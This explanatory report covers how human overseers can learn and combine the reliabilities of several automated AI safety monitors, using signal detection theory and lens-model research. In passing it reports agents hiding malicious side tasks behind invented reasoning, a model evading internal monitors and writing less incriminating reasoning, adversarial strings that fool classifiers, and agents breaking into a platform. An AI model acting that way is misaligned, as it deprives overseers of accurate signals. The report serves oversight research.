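# How human overseers learn to weight several automated safety monitors of unequal reliability

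## What an overseer with several monitors has to learn

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by running programs, editing files and using websites. They produce far more text than people can read, so companies that run agents also run monitors, which are automated systems that examine an AI's behaviour, output or internal activity and give a flag or a score. A human overseer reads these signals and decides whether to investigate, stop or allow the agent's actions. Some monitors are much more reliable than others, so the overseer has to learn how much weight to give each one. Whether people can learn this from experience, and how close they come to the best possible weighting, are largely questions for psychologists, who have studied closely related questions since the 1950s.

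Suppose an agent has just moved a company's customer records to a new database. A text classifier that checked the agent's messages flagged nothing. A second monitor, a language model that read the agent's written reasoning, flagged the agent for copying a password it did not need. A third, a probe of the agent's internal activity, returned 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overseer has to make a decision based on these conflicting signals.

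Overseers can seldom read everything themselves. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to go through the evidence. The team was still unsure whether those models had described the agents' conduct correctly.

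### What each monitor examines

A text classifier uses wording to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and an attacker can exploit this. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) covers attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a prompt. These strings lowered the score of a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa from 0.95 to below 0.05. A classifier's failure to flag a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is harmless if someone had a reason to evade the classifier.

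A model-written review comes from a large language model prompted to read and judge a record of the agent's work. In an experiment from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), each monitor read an agent's tool calls (the commands it sent to other software) and visible reasoning, then gave a rating from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certain harmful behaviour) with a short written assessment. The cases were hard because in 25 of the 50 records the agent planned a malicious side task in a hidden scratchpad and displayed invented, harmless-looking reasoning. Detection rates also vary widely between models, ranging from 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5 among the 19 models tested on the 49 attack prompts in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

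An interpretability probe, or activation probe, is a small model that developers train to read the monitored AI's internal states instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that probes take very little compute to run because the AI computes those internal states anyway. The paper also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, so a probe can monitor one kind of traffic well and another poorly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes with the narrower purpose of detecting reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

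Companies already use these monitors together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company uses to monitor its own agents for misalignment, meaning behavior the developers did not intend. Activation probes form the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Tests like these can measure each monitor's detection rate, which a company could give to its overseers. Otherwise, the overseers have to work out the rates from the cases they review.

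### Putting numbers on a monitor

Psychologists call a signal that people use to predict something a "cue", and what they are predicting the "outcome". Here, each monitor's output is a cue, and the outcome is whether the AI's behaviour was in fact unsafe.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 agent tasks are unsafe, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe, is 2%. If the reasoning monitor flags 16 of the 20 unsafe tasks and 98 of the 980 safe ones, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Its validity is 0.31. Validity measures how strongly a cue is related to the outcome, usually as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

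That looks low for a monitor that catches four in five unsafe tasks, but the base rate explains it. The table shows the same monitor, with unchanged hit and false-alarm rates, on 1,000 tasks of which half are unsafe.

| | 2% of tasks unsafe | 50% of tasks unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tasks flagged | 16 of 20 | 400 of 500 |
| Safe tasks flagged | 98 of 980 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 89% |
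| Validity | 0.31 | 0.70 |

An overseer who learned to rely on this monitor in a training course where half the cases were unsafe would not expect six in seven of its flags to be false at work.

Many monitors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, written d', measures a monitor's quality independently of the threshold. It is the distance between the monitor's average scores for unsafe and safe cases, in standard deviations. If the probe averages 0.5 on unsafe tasks and 0.3 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, its d' is 2. If both sets of scores also follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.4 gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, while a threshold of 0.5 gives 50% and about 2%. The probe's score of 0.4 in the database case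 is halfway between the two averages. Safe and unsafe tasks are equally likely to produce that score, so it should not change the overseer's opinion.

Weight is how much a cue moves an overseer's judgement. It describes the overseer, unlike validity and d', which describe the monitor. If a flag from the reasoning monitor raises an overseer's concern by 30 points out of 100, and a flag from the classifier raises it by 10, the overseer gives the reasoning monitor three times the weight.

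### Better, how much better, and what to do about it

Experience could teach an overseer which monitors are better, how much better they are, and how to act on that. People can learn one of these without the others. A 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, summarized in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999), separates the first two. Fifty-seven people made predictions from three cues over 200 trials. The best weights for the cues were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and participants' weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Participants had the order right, and after the first 40 trials the three weights stayed clearly apart. But they treated the best cue as about twice as important as the worst, when it should have had three times the weight. Their predictions correlated with the true values at about 0.73, when 0.83 was possible. This was a laboratory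 task with cues unrelated to AI.

In the database case, knowing how the monitors rank by reliability would not be enough. An overseer may know that the reasoning monitor is the best of the three and still not know whether its flag should outweigh a classifier that raised no flag and a probe with a middling score. That depends on how much the monitors differ in reliability and how much their information overlaps, both of which go into calculating the ideal weights.

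Even an overseer who knows exactly how reliable each monitor is, and weights them accordingly, can choose the wrong response, because the right one also depends on the consequences of each option. The monitor discussed earlier raised 114 flags, 16 of them correct. If a missed unsafe task takes 40 hours to repair and an investigation takes one hour, investigating every flag takes 114 hours and saves 640. If stopping the agent loses ten hours of work each time, stopping it at every flag loses 1,140 hours to save the same 640. The overseer should therefore investigate this monitor's flags but not stop the agent because of them.

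### Three lines of research

The oldest relevant tradition goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. His lens model describes a person using several imperfect cues to judge something they can't see. It compares how strongly each cue is related to the outcome with how strongly it is related to the person's judgement. Cue-learning experiments apply this model. In the usual form, described in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2012), participants see several cues, each of which predicts an outcome with some probability, usually short of certainty. Holzworth lists 315 references on such learning up to 1999. Some report less favourable results than the 1965 experiment. Smedslund, who ran an early study with several cues in 1955, concluded that people learned, but slowly and inefficiently, with large differences between individuals.

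The measures d', hit rate and false-alarm rate come from signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a decision about whether a noisy observation came from a signal or from background. The theory lets researchers separate two kinds of overseer: those who cannot tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and those who can but set their threshold for action too high or too low.

Research on trust in automation studies when people rely on a machine too much or too little. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) traces current work on trust in AI to this research. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that they had seen to be accurate or that experimenters had described as accurate. But it also cites work in which people trusted computers less than was rational, and other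 work in which people trusted computers too much.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, bring the first two traditions into a general framework for human oversight. They define oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge its effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm. Overseers repeatedly monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and each intervention changes what they monitor next. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to act. Overseers can succeed only if the relevant cues reach them and they notice and correctly interpret those cues. Weighting is part of interpretation, which according to Gaube and colleagues depends on prior beliefs, experience, biases of judgement and the perceived consequences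 of errors. The supports they recommend include feedback on past outcomes.

The framework also divides oversight among several groups of people. Some overseers act on single outputs in real time. Others, such as developers, review aggregate data over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. The people best placed to learn that a monitor has a high false-alarm rate may therefore not be the ones who must decide how to respond to its next flag. Gaube and colleagues tested a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. These were exercises in documenting oversight and did not measure whether anyone weighted the monitors correctly.

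### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people learned the validity of several AI safety monitors, so the evidence has to come from other tasks.

The closest recent experiment used a single signal. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question together with the AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the answer was right and then immediately found out whether it was. The picture didn't help, so they could score well only by learning what the confidence figures meant. For some participants the AI was overconfident, for others it was underconfident, and for one group the figures were reversed, so that high confidence went with wrong answers.

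In the groups whose figures ran in the right direction, people's accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten. A perfect observer could have reached 97%. In the group with backward figures, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group never learned the pattern well enough to exceed 60% in the last 20 trials.

Li and Steyvers fitted a simple model of the learning. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

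log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is the weight on the signal. After each trial the person compares v with the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Then b moves by a fraction of the error, and w moves by a fraction of the error times log(c / (1 − c)). The log term is zero when the stated confidence is 50%, so in this model such a trial can change b but not w. People started with a w of about 0.69. Those who mastered the backward figures ended at −2.15 and the others at 0.01, so the others had stopped using the signal without ever learning to reverse it.

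The result is encouraging for overseers, but the task made learning easy. People had only one signal to learn, the AI's confidence, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with a d' of 4, twice that of the probe in the database case. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied advice from several AIs at once, over 50 prediction tasks. However, its practice phase had only three tasks with the correct answers revealed, and it measured participants' accuracy, reliance, confidence and opinions of the AIs, not what they had learned about each AI's validity.

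An overseer's task is harder than the participants' task in these experiments in at least three respects. The first is that unsafe cases are likely to be rare. The AI in Li and Steyvers' experiment was wrong half the time, so a participant saw about 25 wrong answers in a session with a median length of nine minutes. At a base rate of 2%, an overseer would need to review about 1,250 tasks to see 25 unsafe ones.

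An overseer may also find out late, or never, which flags were right, and one who never finds out has little to learn weights from. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. That minimum comes to about 60 conversations over twelve weeks, not many more than the 50 trials in the confidence experiment, and the tutors got no answer key afterward. They stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had improved the interface. The sample was small and came from one course, and the tutors were reading conversations rather than monitors' signals.

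Finally, a monitor's reliability can change with the AI it watches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That drop could come from better behaviour or from monitoring that misses more. Other OpenAI evaluations support the first explanation, since Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and in tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. An overseer who had spent months with Sol learning how far to trust a reasoning monitor that raises no flags would probably trust it too much with Astra.

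## The weights an ideal overseer would use

To judge how well people weight monitors, researchers need to know the best possible weights. If the monitors' errors are independent, these weights follow from basic probability theory. Errors are independent if a miss by one monitor on an unsafe task does not change the chance that another monitor misses it too, and likewise for false alarms on safe tasks. The best weights are different when monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

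### From signals to a probability

Suppose one task in 1,000 is unsafe and the overseer has three monitors. Monitor A has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Monitor B's rates are 70% and 10%, and monitor C's are 60% and 30%.

Before the overseer sees any monitor's output, the odds that a task is unsafe are 1 to 999. Each signal multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that signal from an unsafe task divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. Monitor A flags 90% of unsafe tasks and 1% of safe ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 90. Silence, meaning no flag, is also a signal. A is silent on 10% of unsafe tasks and 99% of safe ones, so its silence multiplies the odds by about 0.10.

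If A flags a task and B and C do not, the odds become

1/999 × 90 × (0.30/0.90) × (0.40/0.70) ≈ 0.017

which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The overseer can apply the ratios one at a time and in any order. Douer and Meyer (2019) model a person aided by an alarm in this way in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Once the alarm has sounded, the updated probability replaces the base rate in the person's next calculation. Here A's flag raises the probability from 0.1% to 8.3%, and the silences of B and C lower it to 1.7%. An overseer who counted the flag but ignored the silences would overestimate the probability almost fivefold.

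Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + the sum of the signals' log ratios

If h is a monitor's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate, a flag adds log(h/f) to the log odds and a silence adds log((1 − h)/(1 − f)). The table uses base-2 logarithms, so +1 doubles the odds and −1 halves them.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% | 60% |
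| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| A flag multiplies the odds by | 90 | 7 | 2 |
| A silence multiplies the odds by | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Log ratio of a flag | +6.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| Log ratio of a silence | −3.3 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Engineers call this the Chair–Varshney rule, after the two researchers who derived it in 1986 for combining yes-or-no reports from several sensors. According to the survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), the rule is optimal when the reports are independent in the sense above and whoever combines them knows each sensor's rates.

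### Why a flag and a silence differ

Monitor A's flag moves the log odds about twice as far as its silence does. A flag is strong evidence when false alarms are rare, and silence is strong evidence when misses are rare, so a monitor's flags can be more informative than its silences, or the reverse.

The monitor in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference. In the agent's "auto mode", model-based classifiers approve or block its actions in place of the user. The blog gu-log (2026) reports error rates from Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did something its user had not intended. The first stage of the system had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The full system had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% but missed 17%.

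These rates imply that a flag from the first stage multiplies the odds by 11 and a silence divides them by 14. For the full system, a flag multiplies the odds by about 208, but a silence divides them by only 6. An overseer should therefore be more alarmed by a flag from the full system than by one from the first stage, and less reassured by its silence. The factor of 6 is rough because it is based on 52 actions. A true miss rate from about 9% to 30% would fit the data, so a silence from the full system might divide the odds by between 3 and 11.

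An ideal overseer can still give each monitor a single weight. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) starts its derivation from the case where no detector reports anything and adds a fixed amount for each one that does. That amount is the difference between the detector's flag and its silence on the log scale, which is 9.8 for A, 4.4 for B and 1.8 for C. An ideal overseer's judgement shifts by this amount when a monitor goes from silence to a flag, so A should get more than twice the weight of B and more than five times the weight of C.

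### Weighing signals and counting votes

The next table shows what to expect from a million tasks, 1,000 of them unsafe, for every combination of signals.

| Monitors that flag | Unsafe tasks | Safe tasks | Chance that a task is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 378 | 300 | 56% |
| A and B | 252 | 699 | 26% |
| A and C | 162 | 2,697 | 5.7% |
| A only | 108 | 6,294 | 1.7% |
| B and C | 42 | 29,670 | 0.14% |
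| B only | 28 | 69,231 | 0.04% |
| C only | 18 | 267,033 | 0.007% |
| None | 12 | 623,076 | 0.002% |

An overseer who followed the majority vote would investigate a task that only B and C flagged and let through one that only A flagged, even though the second task is 12 times as likely to be unsafe. Over the million tasks, majority voting would catch 834 unsafe tasks and raise about 33,400 false alarms. Following A alone would catch 900, with about 10,000 false alarms.

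A dominates because its weight of 9.8 exceeds the combined weight of B and C, which is 6.2. A task that A flagged is therefore more suspicious than one it did not flag, whatever B and C report. If B and C each had a weight of 5, their two flags would outweigh A's. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* shows when the best rule is a simple majority, when it is to follow the single best expert, and when it lies in between.

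B and C are still useful here. A flags almost 10,900 of the million tasks, which may be more than an overseer has time for. B and C sort these tasks into groups in which the chance that a task is unsafe ranges from 1.7% to 56%.

### When monitors give scores

For monitors that return a score, the usual model assumes that scores for safe tasks and scores for unsafe tasks both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. Rescale the scores so that safe tasks average 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Unsafe tasks then average d'. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other at a score x, and taking the natural logarithm, gives

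log ratio = d' × x − d'²/2

The score's weight is therefore d' itself. The second term is the same for every task and only shifts the starting point.

The probe in the database case had a d' of 2. Its score of 0.4 makes x equal to 1, so the log ratio is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and the odds don't change. A score of 0.6, two standard deviations higher, would make x equal to 3 and the log ratio 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, which would multiply the odds by about 55.

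To combine several independent monitors, the overseer multiplies each rescaled score by that monitor's d' and adds the results. On safe tasks this sum averages 0. On unsafe tasks it averages d'₁² + d'₂² + …, and its variance is that same quantity. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the whole set:

combined d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂² + …)

Psychologists have used this result to study groups of people. Sorkin and Dai (1994) calculated how well a group could detect a signal if it combined its members' estimates perfectly. *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) presents their equations, which weight each member in proportion to that member's d' and reduce to the square-root rule when the members' errors are independent.

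*A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) gives the formula for estimating d' from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. That formula gives A a d' of 3.6, B 1.8 and C 0.8. If all three reported their scores, their combined d' would be 4.1. Weak monitors contribute little because the combination rule squares each d' before adding. Adding C to A, for instance, would raise d' only from 3.6 to 3.7. Jones warns that the assumptions behind such formulas, including bell-shaped and independent noise, are all open to question. For example, if a monitor's scores vary more on unsafe tasks than on safe ones, no single weight is right for the whole range of scores.

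Turning scores into flags loses information. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, calculated the loss for four equally good detectors, each with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Combining their yes-or-no decisions gave a hit rate of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, while combining the raw readings gave 99.98% and 0.1%. They also proved that when equally good detectors report only yes or no, at least three are needed to achieve a higher hit rate than one alone at the same false-alarm rate.

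### Costs set the threshold

The weights lead to a probability, and the overseer still has to decide how high it must be before acting. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard answer from signal detection theory. The overseer should act when the combined likelihood ratio of the signals exceeds

(1 − base rate)/base rate × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

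where each cost is the extra loss compared with responding correctly.

By the earlier figures, an investigation takes one hour and repairing a missed unsafe task takes 40. Investigating a safe task wastes one hour, and missing an unsafe one takes 39 hours more than catching it, so the threshold is 999 × 1/39, or about 26. If only A flags the task, the combined ratio is 17, which is below the threshold. If A and C flag it but B does not, the ratio is 60. The overseer should therefore investigate when A and at least one other monitor flag the task.

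Suppose instead that a missed unsafe task would take 1,000 hours to repair. The threshold drops to 1, so flags from B and C alone, with a combined ratio of 1.4, justify an hour's investigation. A's flag still multiplies the odds by 90, and the ranking of tasks by suspicion doesn't change. Meyer and Kuchar make the same point about a person who judges evidence with the help of an alarm. The alarm should reduce how much other evidence the person requires before acting, and the best size of that reduction depends on how diagnostic the alarm is, regardless of the payoffs.

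The weights also stay the same when the base rate changes, provided the monitors' hit and false-alarm rates don't change. The base rate affects the odds the overseer starts from. Validity does depend on the base rate, as the reasoning monitor's case showed.

Sometimes nobody can quantify the harm from a miss. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the usual alternative, the Neyman–Pearson rule, which sets a limit on false alarms and catches as many real cases as that limit allows. If false alarms are limited to 0.4% of safe tasks, the overseer would again investigate whenever A and at least one other monitor flag the task, and would catch 792 of the 1,000 unsafe tasks.

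### A monitor that is 99.9% accurate and useless

Because 999 tasks in 1,000 are safe, a monitor D that never raises a flag would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than A (99.0%), B (90%) or C (70%). Yet D deserves no weight, because it stays silent whether the task is safe or unsafe. The likelihood ratio of its silence is therefore 1, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. According to Abdelkader and colleagues' survey, any detector whose hit rate equals its false-alarm rate provides no evidence. A monitor that flagged tasks by coin toss would also deserve no weight, though its accuracy would be only 50%.

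Validity reveals the problem, because a signal that never changes cannot be related to the outcome. At this base rate, validity is 0.27 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.02 for C. These values are small, but they rank the monitors correctly.

A theorem supports weighting by accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the department heads of a firm. Their optimal rule gives each member's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that the rule assumes the members' votes are independent and the two possible answers are equally likely.

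If half of all tasks were unsafe, D would be right half the time and the formula would correctly give it a weight of 0. If one task in 1,000 were unsafe, it would give D a weight of 10.0 in base-2 logarithms, ahead of 6.6 for A, 3.2 for B and 1.2 for C. An overseer who only counted how often each monitor was right would make this mistake, but could avoid it by keeping separate counts for unsafe and safe tasks.

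### Rates the overseer has to estimate

So far the overseer has known every monitor's rates exactly. The weights also depend on how often correct signals reach the overseer, who may see them only through a dashboard or a summary. Abdelkader and colleagues give a formula for reports that are sometimes reversed before they arrive. If one report in 20 were reversed, a flag from A would multiply the odds by about 15 instead of 90, and a flag from B by 5 instead of 7. The best monitor's flags lose the most weight because it raises few false alarms, and silences that arrive as flags soon outnumber them.

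Berend and Kontorovich show that when the experts' abilities are unknown, no single rule is best for every set of abilities they might have. Putting success rates from a short record straight into the log formula can fail badly, because a monitor that was right in all of its first five cases would get an infinite weight and outweigh all the others.

A more cautious weight, studied for monitors with short track records, is the observed success rate minus one half. A perfect record then counts for 0.5, and eight right out of ten for 0.3. This rule cannot take full advantage of one outstanding monitor. If two monitors are right 99% and 90% of the time, with safe and unsafe cases equally common, the ideal weight of the better one is about twice that of the other, but under the cautious rule it is only about 1.2 times as large. An overseer with little experience of the monitors may therefore have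 good reason to weight them more equally than the ideal formula would.

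## Knowing the right weights and applying them consistently

An overseer who knows the right weights can still apply them inconsistently. A flag from monitor A might raise this overseer's concern by 60 points on one task and by 40 on an identical task an hour later. Another overseer might apply the wrong weights consistently. Both problems make judgments less accurate, and counting an overseer's mistakes would not show which problem the overseer has. Researchers can tell the two problems apart with Brunswik's lens model.

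### Two regressions and a comparison

Suppose an overseer has reviewed 200 tasks. For each task, a researcher has the scores from three monitors, the overseer's concern on a scale from 0 to 100, and the actual harm, which investigators later measured on the same scale.

The researcher starts with a regression, a calculation that finds the weights whose weighted sum comes closest to some quantity. Here the quantity is the harm:

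harm = b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + b₃ × score₃ + remainder

The b's are the best weights for these 200 tasks, apart from a constant that the researcher adds to fit the scale. The correlation between the weighted sum and the actual harm is the predictability, Re. Re describes the monitors and the tasks, and the overseer has no influence on it.

Next, the researcher runs the same regression on the overseer's concern ratings. The resulting weights describe how the overseer used the monitors, whether or not the overseer could have named them. Consistency, Rs, is the correlation between the weighted sum that uses these weights and the overseer's actual ratings.

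Each task now has two predictions, one from the best weights and one from the overseer's weights. The matching index, G, is the correlation between the two predictions across tasks. It equals 1 if the two sets of weights have the same proportions, even if the overseer's are all half as large.

The overseer's accuracy, which psychologists call achievement and write ra, is the correlation between concern and harm. In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published the equation that connects it to the other measures:

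ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. According to *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), C can differ from zero when the analysis omits something people used, or when they used the cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot capture. An overseer who opened the transcripts and noticed a danger that no monitor had scored would have a positive C.

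An overseer with a G of 0.95, an Re and Rs of 0.80 each, and a C of 0 has an achievement of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.61. Perfect consistency (Rs = 1) would raise achievement to 0.76, while perfect weights (G = 1) would raise it only to 0.64. This overseer therefore has almost five times as much to gain from consistency as from better weights.

The split was more even in the 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, in which people achieved 0.73 out of a possible 0.83. Holzworth also gives their consistency, about 0.90, and the correlation between their predictions and the best possible ones, about 0.85. Dividing 0.85 by 0.90 gives a G of about 0.94. Perfect consistency would have raised achievement to about 0.78, and perfect weights to about 0.75.

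Achievement is a poor measure for comparing overseers who face different base rates, because Re depends on the base rate, as validity does. For the flags of monitors A, B and C, Re would be 0.91 if half of all tasks were unsafe, but it is 0.28 when one task in 1,000 is unsafe. At that lower base rate, an overseer using a weighted sum of those flags could not achieve more than 0.28, even with perfect weights and perfect consistency. G and Rs are better measures of how well someone uses the monitors.

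### Average results

In a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. These covered 259 environments, meaning judgement tasks or conditions, each with its own cues and outcome. On average, 19 people made 88 judgements each in an environment, and the total across all environments was almost 320,000. Some tasks were laboratory exercises with abstract cues, and others were real tasks such as forecasting or diagnosis. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also concludes that achievement is fairly high on average. The figures below come from the working paper.

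Mean achievement was 0.55, with a mean G of 0.81, Rs of 0.80 and Re of 0.79. The median G was 0.91, and the mean was lower because people's weights were far off in a minority of environments. In a typical environment, people's weights produced predictions close to the best ones.

People improved with practice. Over an average of 103 learning trials, G × Rs rose by 0.20 from 0.51. Leaving C aside, this product is the share of the possible achievement that people reached, so they went from about half of it to about 70%. The product does not show whether their weights or their consistency improved more, but a comparison between environments suggests that their weights did. G averaged 0.85 where people could learn over several blocks of trials and 0.70 where they could not, while Rs averaged 0.82 and 0.77. These were different studies with different tasks, but both differences remained when Karelaia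 and Hogarth allowed for predictability and C.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, arguing that managers and physicians seldom find out how accurate their judgements were. That left 31 studies with 49 tasks and 1,055 participants. The results are similar to Karelaia and Hogarth's for environments without learning, which are the fair comparison.

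| | Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | Karelaia and Hogarth, without learning | Kaufmann and colleagues, as measured | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (ra) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The last column gives estimates of the correlations without measurement error. Kaufmann and colleagues had to assume the size of that error in many of the studies. They also counted people's failure to repeat their own judgements as error, although it is part of the inconsistency that Rs is meant to measure. The uncorrected figures are therefore a better guide to how an actual overseer would perform.

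Experience in a field seems to improve people's consistency more than their weights. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts followed their own weights more consistently than novices did, but did not match the best weights any better. In Kaufmann and colleagues' uncorrected results, experts were more consistent than students (0.83 against 0.71) but matched the best weights less closely (a G of 0.57 against 0.69). Only one of their studies gave experts and students the same tasks, so the experts may have had harder ones.

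### What changes with more than three cues

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, while consistency hardly changed. The last three rows of the next table multiply these averages, ignoring C, to compare the two ways people could have improved.

| | Two cues | Three cues | More than three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
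| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Expected achievement | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| With perfect consistency | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| With perfect weights | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Inconsistency hurt people's judgments more than wrong weights did when they had two or three cues, but wrong weights hurt more when they had more than three. An overseer who goes from three monitors to five may therefore need a different kind of help.

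The environments with many cues also differed in other ways, since they included every field study and their cues were more often correlated with one another. An experiment that gives the same people different numbers of cues avoids much of this problem. In *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements*, Goldsberry (1983) had 24 students rate the suitability of imaginary applicants for a secretarial job from three, four or five skill ratings. Each student rated 80 applicants in each of three sessions, after ten practice ratings. Goldsberry told half of the students the exact weights to use and the other half the order of importance, so they had nothing to learn by trial and error.

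G fell from 0.97 with three ratings to 0.91 with four and 0.84 with five. Consistency fell from 0.94 with three ratings to 0.89 with four and stayed there with five. The best weights also changed with the number of ratings, which may explain some of these declines. But students who had the exact weights did no better than those who knew only their order. With five ratings, G was 0.85 for students with the exact weights and 0.83 for those who knew only the order.

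The best weights for the five ratings were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the ratings were uncorrelated and equally spread, adding them up without weighting them would have given a G of 0.95. Students who had the exact weights in front of them therefore matched those weights less closely than a simple sum would have. They had to do all the arithmetic in their heads, and some probably left out a rating or two.

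This result complicates the usual reading of the lens model, in which G is "knowledge" and Rs is "control". Goldsberry uses these labels for a distinction that goes back to Hammond and Summers in 1972. G is calculated from people's judgements, so it measures the weights they use, which can be worse than the weights they know. An overseer with a low G may therefore still know how reliable the monitors are.

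Goldsberry's students also rated some applicants twice. If their departures from their own weights had been entirely random, the two ratings would have correlated at about Rs squared, or 0.79 with four or five cues. The actual correlation was 0.83, so most of the inconsistency was random variation rather than the result of a more complex rule that a weighted sum had missed.

In a second experiment, 48 other students judged applicants on four ratings each, with 15, 10 or 5 seconds per applicant. Shortening the time from 15 to 5 seconds lowered average consistency from about 0.94 to 0.88, while G fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. If the same holds for monitors, hurrying overseers would mainly make their judgements less consistent, and adding monitors would mainly distort the weights. Both experiments used simple numerical ratings and a rule that predicted the right answer perfectly, which no set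 of monitors does.

### Good weights, unevenly applied

Results with a high G and a lower Rs have encouraged the view that people learn the weights and fail only to apply them consistently. *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) is a clear example. Nine students estimated the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and saw the true price after each estimate. The weights that set the prices were 200, 50, 100 and 400, in that order.

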